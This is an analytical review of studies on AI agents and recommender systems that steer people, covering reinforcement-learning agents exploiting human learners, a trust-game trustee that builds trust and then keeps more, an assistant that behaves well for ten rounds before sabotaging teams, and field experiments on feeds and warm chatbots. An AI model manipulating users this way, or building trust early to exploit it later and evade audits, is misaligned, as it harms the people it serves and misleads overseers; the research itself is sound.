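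Some simulated players occasionally tried the other option, got no reward, and went straight back to the target. The agent learned to place a reward on the other option immediately after such a failed attempt, when the player was least likely to try it again.

The choice task fits the definition of shaping fairly well. Each piece of feedback affects later choices through what the person learns, and timing the rewards this way would not work if people did not learn from them. The feedback changes the person's belief about which option pays, but participants wanted the smiley faces, worth one cent each, both before and after. Their mistaken belief was a sensible conclusion from what they had seen, so the result is weaker evidence of a flaw in human reasoning than the paper's title might suggest.

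### Good models, bad models and no model

An agent that practised on one kind of learner did much worse on another. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one agent to steer Q-learners and another to steer people, then swapped them. All the percentages in this table come from simulated learners:

| Agent trained to steer | Target picks by imitation Q-learners | Target picks by imitation people |
|---|---|---|
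| Q-learners | 73.8% | 58.1% |
| People | 55.2% | 76.4% |

The agents had learned different tactics. The agent for Q-learners needed to give only a few rewards on the target in the first half to keep their chance of choosing it at 70% to 80%, as long as the other option gave no rewards. Towards the end, it used up the other option's rewards and rewarded the target more often to cancel their effect. The agent for people relied more on opening with a run of rewards and on reacting to each person's recent choices.

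This is a practical example of a result from the theory of steering, that an optimizer needs to know something about the learner. This requirement offers people only modest protection, because the data that produced the successful agent came from a few hundred people doing the task normally, and recommender systems and assistants collect such data all the time.

Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, describe the contest entry that steered people most successfully. Surprisingly, it contained no model of learning and no neural network. They guessed that people like regular patterns and wrote a rule by hand, which they named RaCaS, for "Regularity as Carrot and Stick".

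At first, the rule rewards every second pick of the target, then every third, every fourth and every fifth, and towards the end the intervals shorten again. If the participant tries the other option, the pattern stops and starts again only after they return to the target. The rule places rewards on the other option only when the target is also due to give one, so a participant who has spotted the pattern will be choosing the target to confirm it. Any remaining rewards go to the final picks.

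The contest organisers tested the entries on more than 3,000 people, each playing against one entry. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues submitted two slightly different versions of RaCaS. Participants chose the target 70.4% of the time under one and 69.2% under the other, or 69.8% on average, so the result wasn't a chance effect in one group of participants. Both versions beat the best schedule that was fixed in advance.

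That is almost the same as the figure for Dezfouli and colleagues' agent, but the two results come from different groups of participants, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The similarity does suggest that a designer with a good hunch about people could steer them about as well without machine learning, at least in this task. A learning system still matters because it can find such a tactic without anyone having the hunch or knowing that the system has found one.

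Shani-Narkiss and colleagues argue that their result is hard to explain if people learn only from rewards, because participants seemed to value the pattern itself. They acknowledge that the experiment doesn't show whether people wanted to predict rewards, feel in control or avoid uncertainty. The feedback also contributed in a simpler way. As participants chose the other option less, RaCaS could hide more of that option's rewards, so it rewarded participants less often when they did try it. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues call this a vicious circle. Because the pattern and the hidden rewards acted together, the 69.8% doesn't measure how much people like patterns.

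Participants lost rewards by favoring the target. Those who divided their picks fairly evenly collected 28 rewards on average, while the rest collected 24.6. Many of the other option's rewards were available in the last few picks and went unclaimed, though anyone still exploring would have found them. The average participant did no better than random choice, which would be expected to collect 25.

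### Placing the traps where people slip

In Dezfouli and colleagues' second experiment, the agent controlled the order in which people saw shapes instead of what they earned. People saw one shape on each of 350 trials. Nine times out of ten it was a "go" shape, such as an orange circle, and they had to press the space bar. Otherwise it was a "no-go" shape, such as a blue triangle, and they had to do nothing. Pressing for a no-go shape or failing to press for a go shape counted as an error. The agent could not change how many shapes of each type appeared.

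The researchers trained the imitation on 770 people who had seen the shapes in random order, then tested the agent on 139 others. People made an average of 11.7 errors with the agent's order and 9.5 with a random one. That is about 23% more, but only about two extra errors in 350 trials. Both averages exclude people who made 32 or more errors, so they describe reasonably attentive participants.

The agent placed more of the no-go shapes late in the task, when people were more likely to press by mistake. It didn't put them all at the end, because people would then have needed to stay alert only briefly. Unlike the agent in the choice task, it received no information about the person it was playing, so it couldn't react to their mistakes.

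This looks more like exploiting a fixed weakness than shaping. The agent puts the difficult moments where people's attention already lapses in a long, repetitive task. The order of the shapes may also have affected alertness, so the distinction isn't entirely clear, but the agent gained nothing from teaching people a new expectation.

The go/no-go experiment also shows that a long planning horizon doesn't guarantee shaping. The agent's training counted errors over all 350 trials, just as the other agent's training counted all 100 picks. But the go/no-go agent used the long horizon to arrange trials on which people were likely to make errors, and had little need to change the people themselves.

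### Generosity as an investment

The third experiment comes closest to showing investment, the clearest sign of shaping. People played ten rounds of a trust game as the investor, with the agent as the trustee. In each round the investor received 20 units and could send any part of them to the trustee. The experimenter tripled the amount sent, and the trustee chose to repay 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the tripled sum.

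Dezfouli and colleagues first had 232 people play against a trustee that repaid random proportions of what they sent. People generally sent more after a round in which they got a larger share back. Because the proportions were random, this is good evidence that the repayments changed how much people sent next.

Two agents practiced against a model trained on these games to imitate human play. One, called MAX, earned a reward in each round equal to the units it kept. The other, called FAIR, received no reward until the last round, when it was penalized in proportion to the gap between its total earnings and the investor's. MAX then played 209 people and FAIR played 155.

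MAX opened with large repayments, sharply reduced them once investors were sending more, and repaid nothing in the last round. If its training had counted only the current round, it would never have repaid anything, because repaying units lowers its earnings in that round. Cautious investors got back an especially large share. When someone sent only about 20% of their units early in the game, MAX repaid up to 75% of the tripled amount.

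Suppose a cautious investor sends 4 units, which the experimenter triples to 12. A trustee who keeps everything earns 12, while one who repays 75% earns 3, giving up 9 units. Each additional unit the investor sends later is also tripled, so the generosity is worthwhile if it leads the investor to send more than three additional units in the remaining rounds and the trustee keeps what they produce. In the last round, repaying only reduces the trustee's earnings because there are no later investments to gain. A trustee trained to maximize its total earnings over all ten rounds therefore repays generously at first and little by the end, as MAX did.

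The shaper in the language model experiments behaved the same way, but the target in the trust game was a human.

MAX earned significantly more from people than the random trustee or FAIR did. This comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the random trustee gave back half of what it received on average. A trustee who never repaid anything might also have beaten the random trustee, provided people didn't cut their investments by half or more. Dezfouli and colleagues don't report testing such a trustee on people. The evidence that generosity paid off is that the agent learned not to keep everything in the practice games, though it could have done so from the start, and that people responded to repayments in the random games. Both findings are fairly solid, but a direct comparison with a stingy trustee would have been better.

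FAIR also had to shape its investors' choices, because a trustee can equalize the earnings only if the investor sends at least 5 units. If the investor sends x units, the players have 20 + 2x between them after the tripling, so an equal share is 10 + x each. The trustee holds only 3x, which is less than 10 + x when x is below 5. In that case, the investor finishes the round ahead even if the trustee keeps everything.

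When investments were low, FAIR, like MAX, started with high repayments to raise investments to a level where it could even out the earnings. After that, its repayments followed the investments. When the investor put in 10 units, FAIR returned about 30% of the tripled amount, leaving both players with around 20 units. The gap in earnings was smaller with FAIR than with MAX or the random trustee.

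The two agents could look the same to an investor at first, since both repaid generously to build trust. They differed in how they used that trust later. A user trying to tell whether an assistant's early helpfulness is a trap would face the same difficulty, as would an auditor who watched only the first few rounds.

One-off persuasion needs no such build-up. A chatbot that persuades someone to give ten pounds to charity gets its reward as soon as the money arrives, whereas MAX earned its largest rewards from decisions the investor made after the agent had started being generous.

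### A harmful assistant that starts out harmless

*Learning to Lie* (2025) tested an AI assistant on 25 human teams. This assistant also behaved well at first, acting normally for 10 rounds before spending 15 rounds trying to damage the team's decisions. It chose its attacks using a model of people from cognitive psychology for 12 teams and a model built from data with machine learning for the other 13.

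Teams facing the data-driven attacker scored significantly lower than predicted from their first ten rounds. Teams facing the psychological attacker also seemed to score lower, but with so few teams this could have been chance (p = 0.12). The difference between the two attackers was significant. In the choice contest, however, a hand-written psychological rule beat every other entry, so the experiments give conflicting evidence on whether a learned model of people is the better tool. The answer probably depends on how good the psychological hunch is and how complicated the task is.

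The ten harmless rounds resemble MAX's generosity, but the researchers decided in advance when the attack would begin. The assistant didn't learn through training that behaving well first would make the later attack more effective. The experiment shows that people can be vulnerable to an assistant that behaves well and then attacks, but it provides much less evidence about whether an assistant would learn to wait.

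### What might have changed inside the participants

Dezfouli and colleagues measured what people did when steered. In *Attractor Inversion* (2026), George, Iyer and colleagues try to work out how such steering affects the way people decide. They analyse a two-option choice task and a go/no-go task, fitting recurrent networks to people's behaviour. Each network has only four units, so it is simple enough to examine directly.

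They look for "fixed points", the levels at which a person's preference settles when the same choice keeps bringing the same result. If someone keeps picking the left option and getting nothing, their preference for it shifts less after each pick until it settles at the fixed point for unrewarded left picks. If every left pick were rewarded, the preference would settle at a different fixed point.

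In the choice task, the fixed point for unrewarded picks of one option moved from −0.24 in ordinary play to +1.11 under a steering agent. If these numbers are log-odds, as the units elsewhere in the analysis suggest, they correspond to choosing the option about 44% and 75% of the time. People normally drifted slightly away from the option when it gave no reward, but they stayed with it under the agent's influence.

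Two versions of the analysis reach different conclusions from the same numbers. In one, the agents reshape the entire landscape of fixed points. In the other, George and colleagues report that only specific parts of the landscape change, and that the fixed points for rewarded picks in the choice task show no significant change (p = 0.396). The narrower claim better fits both the numbers and the agent's tactics in the choice task. The agent rewarded the target only some of the time, which gave people practice in choosing it despite repeated failures.

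If this is right, the agents changed how people learn from disappointment, as well as what they believe about which option pays. But a network fitted to people's choices in a rigged task will also pick up the patterns of that task. If an unrewarded choice of the target usually comes shortly before a rewarded one, a sensible person will stay with the target, and the fitted network will show a different fixed point even though the person learns in the same way as before. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to move the same people to an ordinary task afterwards and see whether they still persisted after unrewarded choices.

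George and colleagues also report that 36% of people resisted the steering, and that these people had started out close to indifferent between the options. Across individuals, the starting fixed point predicted susceptibility with a correlation of −0.60, which accounts for a little over a third of the variation.

If susceptibility means how far a person moved from their own starting point, part of this correlation would appear even without any real difference between people. Anyone whose starting level the researchers estimated too low would seem to have moved up further than they did, and anyone estimated too high would seem to have moved up less. The reported slope of −0.86 is close to the −1 that would result if people all ended up in much the same place wherever they started. Some people may still be harder to steer, but predicting who they are before the steering begins is a stronger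 claim that needs a test on new people.

The analysis leads to a proposal for audits. A regulator or company could fit one of these small networks to a user's logs, extract the fixed point for unrewarded choices, and raise an alarm if it drifts outside the normal range. The auditor would not need access to the system doing the steering. However, a laboratory task records exactly which choices were rewarded, while a feed does not record whether a viewer found a video rewarding. People's habits also change for reasons unrelated to a recommender, so an alarm would not identify the cause of the change.

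### From a few cents to a feed

Among studies with real people, Dezfouli and colleagues' work goes further than most towards meeting all three conditions for a claim of shaping. In the choice and trust tasks, the agents' feedback changed what people did in later rounds, training rewarded the agents for those changes, and the agents learned tactics that made sense only because people would change. However, those later rounds came only minutes afterwards, and the researchers did not report checking whether any effect lasted beyond the task. The weeks-long studies of AI assistants cover a longer period.

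The researchers also set the agents' goals. MAX's reward was the money it kept, and the agent in the choice task earned a point each time a person took the target. A company that trains a feed on watch time does not instruct it to change anyone's beliefs. These experiments therefore show that ordinary reinforcement learning can find ways to steer people when steering is the most reliable way to get a high score. They do not show how often that is the case in commercial systems, which depends on what the company measures and for how long.

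When CSIRO (2021), the Australian research agency where Dezfouli worked, announced the results, he called the research theoretical and its implications "potentially quite staggering". The agents had finished training before they played the participants, although the agency's account could suggest that they worked out people's weaknesses during the game. They responded to each person's choices, much as a chess program responds to each move, but their policies did not change during play.

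Letting a system practise on an imitation of people is arguably more worrying than letting it experiment on people directly, because it needs only records of normal behaviour. Experimenting on people for hundreds of thousands of rounds would be slow, and someone might notice. Carroll and colleagues' method of forecasting preference shifts already trains an imitation of this kind on a recommender's logs. Its purpose is to make recommenders safer, but a less careful designer could let a system practise on the same network.

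Dezfouli and colleagues describe how a designer could improve the imitation further. If an agent fails on real people, the designer adds the failed games to the training data, retrains the imitation and trains a new agent against it. They conjecture that repeating this will usually lead to the behaviour the designer wants, but they did not try it. It would address the main weakness of the approach, which is that an agent may push people into situations the original data never covered, where the imitation's predictions are poor.

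Participants in the choice task received 40 cents for taking part and one cent for each reward, so the difference between the open-minded players and the others under RaCaS came to about three cents. People may have stayed with the target because checking the alternative wasn't worth the effort, and they might explore more with more money at stake. But most choices in a feed have even smaller stakes, and people rarely compare alternatives carefully before watching a 20-second video.

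How much control the machine has probably matters more. In the choice task, the agent supplied all the evidence about the two options, and the participant could not ask a friend, look up the answer or play a different game, as a viewer can. Attempts to influence people in everyday settings have often worked less well than hoped. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which the average effect of nudges, after a correction for unpublished failures, was 0.04 standard deviations and could have been zero. The effect of RaCaS was 1.16 standard deviations.

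Many nudges change a single decision, such as which box is already ticked on a form, whereas RaCaS responded to a person 100 times in a row and used each choice to plan the next reward. The difference between their effects therefore doesn't measure the gap between the laboratory and real life. A feed also responds to each choice, over far more rounds than RaCaS, but it has much less control over what else its viewers see. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues expect their rule to work less well outside the laboratory. They also say they chose many of its details arbitrarily, so a designer who tuned it could probably steer people further.

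## Field evidence on recommender systems and preference change

Field studies show how much people change when friends, newspapers and other apps influence them as well as the feed. Whether training could reward a feed for such changes depends on what the platform optimises, which platforms only occasionally publish.

### What platforms train recommenders to maximise

YouTube has used reinforcement learning with a horizon of several hours. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that learned from logs of what earlier recommenders had shown people and how they reacted. Training credited each video a viewer clicked with that viewer's activity over the next 4 to 10 hours, and gave no credit to videos the viewer ignored.

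This gives the model an incentive to change viewers for the rest of the evening, for instance by getting them hooked on a long series, but no reward for creating an interest that only increases viewing next month. Because skipped videos had no effect on the model's choices, it would also be hard for the model to learn that repeatedly showing chess to someone who skips it can eventually create a chess fan.

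Because older recommenders had produced the logs, Chen and colleagues reweighted each example:

weight = (new model's probability of recommending the video ÷ older recommenders' probability) × reward over the following hours

Without the ratio, the model would favour whatever its predecessors had shown most. A complete correction would also account for how likely the new model is to bring a viewer to that point in a session, and for what it would recommend afterwards. Chen and colleagues left these factors out because they make the estimates very noisy. Each video was therefore credited with what followed when older recommenders chose the rest of the session. This undervalues an early recommendation that needs different videos to follow it, such as the mixed batch that gave the documentary viewer a taste for gossip, at least until the model retrains on newer data.

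The model also had limited control over what people saw, because it was one of many that nominated videos and a separate system ranked the nominations. In live tests lasting several days, the largest increase in viewing time from a single change was 0.85%. Another change had no significant effect on viewing time but increased the number of videos people watched by 0.53%, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign of more enjoyment. Viewing figures alone can't establish whether people enjoyed the videos more or whether their tastes changed.

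More recent accounts suggest that long horizons are spreading but are not yet standard. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), which describes a ranking method for Pinterest, notes that many existing methods prioritize immediate engagement over keeping users long term. It identifies no earlier reinforcement learning system that explicitly optimized for long-term return visits at Pinterest's scale while also working out which recommendations led to those visits. Its own method is simpler. It predicts which items a user will save and revisit, and ranks them highest.

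*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) extends the YouTube approach by correcting for several steps instead of one. The resulting recommender beat versions trained to predict individual choices, but the main evidence is an estimate from logs that relies on a model of how users respond.

| System | What earns reward | How far ahead |
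|---|---|---|
| X's feed, 2026 | Predicted reactions to a post, such as likes and replies | The next reaction |
| Session-level recommender, 2026 | User feedback, including how much of an item someone listens to | One session |
| YouTube model, 2018 | Clicks and other activity | 4 to 10 hours |
| Pinterest method, 2025 | Predicted saves and return visits | Until the user comes back |

In Krueger and colleagues' terms, at least some of these systems have an incentive to change users. The YouTube model could gain from changes in users that last for hours, and the Pinterest method could gain from users forming a habit of saving things and returning to them. Retraining, or choosing the versions that retain users best, could lengthen the horizon further, even for a feed like X's. But none of these accounts includes a test of whether the recommender acts on the incentive.

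### Switching the algorithm off on Facebook and Instagram

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports a field experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. The researchers switched a sample of consenting users from the default algorithm to a feed that showed the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook, but their political attitudes did not detectably change.

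The same collaboration between Meta and outside academics tried showing people fewer posts from like-minded sources and, separately, fewer reshared posts. Neither change affected attitudes, according to *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, a Niskanen Center podcast episode with Guess.

Garcia (2023), in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, concludes that these results show the limits of changing feeds to reduce polarisation. This conclusion doesn't rule out that the feeds polarised people earlier, since changing a feed won't necessarily reverse its past effects.

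### Switching the algorithm on at X

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effects of switching the algorithmic feed on and of switching it off. In the summer of 2023, X let people choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one that showed only accounts they followed. The researchers recruited active US users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned them to one of the feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had started on the chronological feed and 3,759 on the algorithmic one.

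The researchers compared people who switched with people who had started on the same feed and stayed there. The effects, in standard deviations, were:

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14* | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11* | 0.04 |
| Seeing investigations of Donald Trump as unacceptable | 0.08* | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12* | 0.01 |
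| All policy and news attitudes combined | 0.12* | 0.02 |
| Partisanship and hostility towards the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |

An asterisk marks effects significant at the 5% level. The effects, measured in standard deviations, correspond to modest but noticeable differences. For example, 25.2% of those who switched the algorithm on considered the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

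The effect probably begins with what the algorithm shows. Gauthier and colleagues used a browser extension to collect the first 100 posts that participants would see on each feed. Posts from news organisations appeared 58% less often on the algorithmic feed, while posts from political activists appeared 27% more often. The algorithm promoted conservative posts more than liberal ones. People who switched the algorithm on then became more likely to follow conservative activists. Those who switched it off did not follow noticeably different kinds of accounts from those who kept it on.

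This could explain why turning an algorithm off has so little effect. By then, people have followed some of the accounts it promoted, and the chronological feed keeps showing posts from those accounts. Gauthier and colleagues estimate that the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had kept it off, though only a small group supplied the data.

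The evidence that new follows outlast exposure to the algorithm is indirect. The researchers collected the lists of followed accounts once, after the final survey, and did not observe anyone switch from chronological to algorithmic and back. They base their claim on people who used the algorithm before the study, whose follows stayed much the same after seven weeks without it. New follows would probably last too, since unfollowing someone takes a deliberate step. But participants answered the final survey while still on their assigned feed, so the experiment doesn't show whether their new opinions would have lasted.

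The people who had originally chosen the chronological feed may also be unusual. They were slightly older and more educated, and used X more often. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the result, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that personality traits, such as a desire for control, could affect both which feed people choose and how they respond to it. The effects seemed to come mainly from Republicans and independents, who may have been more receptive to conservative posts.

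### When the researchers do the ranking

Piccardi and colleagues (2025) also experimented on X, but they changed the order of posts within the algorithmic feed. According to Gauthier and colleagues, a browser extension moved posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down, and this affected how people felt about the other party. An expert writing for Science Media Centre Spain suggests that the study helps reconcile the mixed results, because experiments that only adjust how much people see from each political side often have little effect, whereas this one targeted hostility. The expert also cautions that the experiment took place in the most heated phase of the 2024 US election, among people whose feeds were already full of politics, and measured short-term effects.

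Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a website that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments on it with 8,883 people. In three of them, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each subsequent video from four recommendations, watching up to five in total. For some participants, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the last video, and for others only two did. The average session lasted 23 minutes. The researchers measured policy attitudes on a scale from 0 to 1 about a week before the session and again right after it.

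The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Among conservatives, the liberal share of chosen videos was 12 percentage points lower than with balanced recommendations, about what random clicking would produce. Opinions moved much less, and most effects were indistinguishable from zero. The two exceptions were shifts of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates who started with a conservative video. The experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04, so they would probably have detected a larger short-term shift.

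Liu and colleagues also tested the "rabbit hole" theory that recommendations become steadily more extreme. They found no escalation in YouTube's actual recommendations, where extreme videos led to slightly more moderate ones. In the fourth experiment, they assigned people videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more so. The escalation had no detectable polarising effect either.

Slanted recommendations did not consistently keep viewers on the platform longer. They added 7.3 minutes to the average session for one group of moderates who started with a liberal video, but cut 4.9 minutes for another group who started with a conservative one. If real viewers vary this much, a recommender trained on watch time would have no general incentive to polarise its audience, though it could still have an incentive to polarise particular viewers.

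In both studies, the researchers decided how to rank the content, so the experiments show how people respond to a feed but not what a ranking system would learn to do.

### Audits that separate choice from recommendation

When someone watches extreme videos on YouTube, the recommender may have led them to the videos, or they may have searched for them. Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) separated the two explanations with bots that first copied a real user's viewing history. If a bot then follows the recommendations while the real user chooses freely, the difference between what the two watch reflects the user's own choices.

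YouTube's recommendations were more moderate than what users chose to watch. Brown (2024), in *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*, quotes co-author Manoel Ribeiro as saying that someone who followed the algorithm at random would probably see less radical content than in typical use. Liu and colleagues report that the recommendations soon stopped reflecting a bot's extremist viewing history once the bot switched to moderate videos.

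Other audits are less reassuring. In a study cited by Liu and colleagues, Haroon and colleagues used 100,000 automated accounts and argued that YouTube directs right-wing users towards ideologically extreme content, although the videos became only slightly more extreme over a sequence.

Audits of this kind can't detect whether a recommender shapes its users' preferences. A bot has no tastes that could change, so it shows what the system recommends but not how those recommendations affect a viewer over time. The viewing histories also come from people who may have used the recommender for years. If it gave someone a taste for radical videos in 2018, an audit that begins with that person's later viewing history counts the taste as the user's own. Hosseinmardi and colleagues' result is good evidence that the recommender was not steering its current viewers towards radical content, but it doesn't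 show where their preferences came from.

### Why weeks do not settle years

Slow changes are hard to detect in short experiments. If a feed moved opinions by 0.002 a week on Liu and colleagues' scale, the shift after seven weeks would be 0.014, which an experiment as sensitive as theirs would probably miss. After five years at the same pace, the shift would be 0.52, about half the scale.

Effects can also build on each other. Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, give a simple model of boredom in which

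watch time = video quality × attention

next attention = ½ × attention + video quality

With videos of quality 0.5, attention settles at 1 and watch time at 0.5. If the platform raises quality to 1, watch time immediately doubles to 1. Attention then grows, which raises watch time to 1.5, then 1.75, and gradually toward 2. An experiment that stopped after the first step would measure only a third of the eventual increase.

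Real effects may instead fade or level off. Gauthier and colleagues' raw averages hint that they level off. After seven weeks on the algorithm, 40.9% of the people who had switched it on expressed negative views of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 41.0% of those who had used it from the start. If the two groups were otherwise alike, this would suggest that most of the effect arrives within weeks, but they had chosen different feeds in the first place.

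The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*, a summary from one researcher's university, suggests that opinions on current issues may shift faster than political identities. Seven weeks may be too short for an independent to become a Republican.

Even an experiment lasting years could not easily measure the total effect of algorithmic feeds on a society, because people in the comparison group would still talk to friends who use the feeds and read journalists who find stories there. If the feeds influenced both groups, the difference between them would understate the total effect.

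The null results count strongly against the claim that a single session of slanted recommendations radicalises most viewers, and against the hope that a chronological feed would quickly calm people down. They provide much weaker evidence about slow changes or small vulnerable groups, as Liu and colleagues stress.

### Whether the feed learned to cause the change

The X experiment provides the best evidence here that a deployed feed changed people's opinions, but it doesn't show that training rewarded the feed for changing them. Conservative activists may write posts that attract many reactions, so a system that predicts reactions would promote those posts, and readers' opinions might shift as a side effect. Posts on the algorithmic feed averaged nearly five times as many likes as those on the chronological feed, which fits this explanation. Such a side effect would not count as shaping, because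 the system would promote the same posts even if nobody's opinion changed.

The company's own decisions could also matter. Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects depend on the platform owner's preferences, although they cite earlier research that found the algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company.

A shift in people's opinions counts as shaping only if it makes them engage more and the system has learned to exploit this. Engagement did rise when people switched the algorithm on, but a feed full of popular posts would raise it even if the system had not learned to shape opinions.

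*Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* reports that TikTok showed bots more Republican than Democratic content. It compares this skew with the skew expected if recommendations had depended only on measures such as views, likes, shares and followers. This comparison can help show whether the skew comes from popularity, but not whether the recommender gains from changing its viewers, because the bots don't change.

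A platform could test this directly by giving one random group of users a recommender trained on the next click and another group a recommender trained on several months of activity, then moving both groups to the same neutral feed. Shaping would be a plausible explanation if the second recommender got fewer early clicks than the first, its users' tastes shifted in a direction that raised engagement later, and the shift persisted on the neutral feed. Outsiders can't run this experiment because they can't train or deploy the recommenders.

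Even the platform's own engineers could miss such changes, because many recommenders represent a viewer's preferences as fixed, as Dean and colleagues point out.

### People who train their feeds

Users can also steer recommenders. Cen and colleagues study people who "strategise" by choosing their clicks partly to influence later recommendations. Someone might skip a celebrity clip they would enjoy because they don't want a week of celebrity clips, or play a children's song in a private window to keep it out of their music recommendations.

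Skipping the clip can be an investment. Suppose the clip is worth 1 to a viewer, but clicking on it would replace five later science videos with gossip videos, each worth 0.5 less to the viewer. Skipping the clip gives up 1 now but avoids losing 2.5 later. The viewer accepts a small loss to change what the recommender learns, much as MAX did with investors in the trust game.

When users choose what to click in order to shape their feeds, the field evidence is harder to interpret because their clicks don't simply reflect their tastes. For example, Carroll and colleagues' method for inferring preferences from logs would count a clip skipped for this reason as evidence of dislike. Some of the people who followed conservative activists on X may also have been customising their feeds, with no change in what they wanted to read. Their follows would still affect what they saw later, which might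 then change their opinions.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that YouTube's recommendations quickly stop reflecting a user's past viewing. This suggests that users can retrain a feed fairly fast, at least if they change their behaviour as consistently as a bot. They also need to know which actions affect their recommendations. On X, someone who replies angrily to a post may see more like it if replies count in a post's favour. Blocking or muting the account is a safer way to object, since those actions carry negative weights.

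## Long-term studies of people who use AI assistants

Researchers have followed people who use AI assistants for periods from a few days to a year, and most report that users changed in some way. Suppose a student talks to a chatbot every evening for a month and comes to think of it as a friend. This is an effect of design if it happens only with a chatbot that a company has made warm and chatty, and an effect of use if it would happen with any chatbot she used that often. It is a learned effect if the chatbot became warm because students who see it as a friend stay subscribed and training rewarded it for that. Only a learned effect would show that the system shapes people.

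An experiment can separate the effects of an assistant's design from the effects of using an assistant at all by randomly assigning people to different versions. Differences between the groups come from the design, while changes that all groups share come from use or from something else that happened to everyone during the study. To find out whether an assistant learned to produce an effect, researchers would also have to vary what its training rewarded, and none of the studies below did.

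### A month with a warmer or colder chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how much a chatbot seeks a relationship with its user. A relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, simulates emotion, claims to have lived experience and discloses more about "itself" as the weeks go by. The researchers used Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. As a language model processes text, it turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations. Kirk and colleagues trained a steering vector v, a list of numbers that pushes the activations towards relationship-seeking replies:

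activations ← activations + λv

The model is warmest at λ = 1, behaves as usual at λ = 0, and is cold and formal at λ = −1. This method gives finer control than a written instruction, and users can't easily override it through conversation.

The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five values of λ. Participants talked to their model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% finished. Half discussed personal and emotional topics and the rest discussed government policy. The table shows how far the relationship-seeking models (λ above 0) were ahead of the relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0) on 100-point scales:

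| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was, first session | 11 |
| How engaging the model was, twentieth session | 4 |
| How helpful the model was, average over the month | 0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by the model | 10.3 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | 6.0 |
| Seeing the model as a friend more than a tool | 14.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 |

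The relationship-seeking models' lead in engagingness shrank partly because their ratings fell by 0.17 points per session, or only about three points in a month. Slightly more than half of the narrowing came from the relationship-avoiding models, whose ratings rose by 0.19 points per session.

Sadness at the end of conversations, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress, rose in every group by about 1.9 points a week, and somewhat faster with warmer models. Over the same month, people felt less and less understood, especially by the warmer models. Kirk and colleagues compare this to a pattern in addiction research, where people keep wanting something they like less and less. But most of the rise in distress came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so it may be a reaction to the coming loss more than a steadily growing attachment.

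The researchers also sorted participants into four categories by whether their liking and their distress had risen or fallen. In 23% of participants, distress rose while liking fell. That figure is not an estimate of how many became dependent, because some people would land in this category even if their ratings had drifted at random. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. One more person showed the pattern for every 23 who talked to a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one.

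A month of conversations with relationship-seeking models made no measurable difference to participants' emotional health or social lives. Participants felt better immediately after talking to these models, but this benefit faded over the weeks.

Kirk and colleagues also had another 1,506 people talk to the model once and questioned them a month later. The model's warmth had no detectable effect on their interest in AI companionship or their belief that AI systems are conscious, although it had raised both in the month-long trial. This suggests that such changes need repeated exposure. But participants in the month-long trial answered right after talking to the model, while the others hadn't used it for a month, so the difference could also come from how recent the exposure was. The study also doesn't show whether the effects of the longer trial would have lasted.

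The researchers set λ by hand, so the differences between groups come from that choice, but the results suggest what training would favour. A company that trained on ratings of first conversations would see an 11-point advantage for warmth, nearly three times the advantage that remained after twenty sessions. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking had increased by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model corresponded to a λ of about 0.3, not far from 0.5, where most of the effects on people peaked.

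Kirk and colleagues suspect that training on short-term preferences helps to explain the trend. Companies also deliberately choose a friendly tone, and the trend alone isn't enough to tell how much each contributed. Even if training on ratings explains all of it, people liked the warm models from the first conversation, so training could have exploited a preference they already had, without rewarding models for changing users later.

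### Changes that appear with every version

Personalisation might make people grow closer to an assistant, since a chatbot that can use details from earlier conversations can give advice that fits. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 992 people who discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of earlier conversations, another's received a profile based on a long survey, and the control group's had no information about the user.

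In all three groups, closeness to the chatbot rose by 0.15 points per session, on a scale where the average was about 4.2. Ratings of competence and usefulness each rose by 0.14 per session, and people reported deeper conversations and a greater willingness to follow the chatbot's advice. The effects per session were small, between 0.08 and 0.19 standard deviations, but by the fifth day closeness had risen by about 0.6 points. Closeness rose about as fast in the control group, whose chatbot started afresh every day, so personalisation can't explain the rise.

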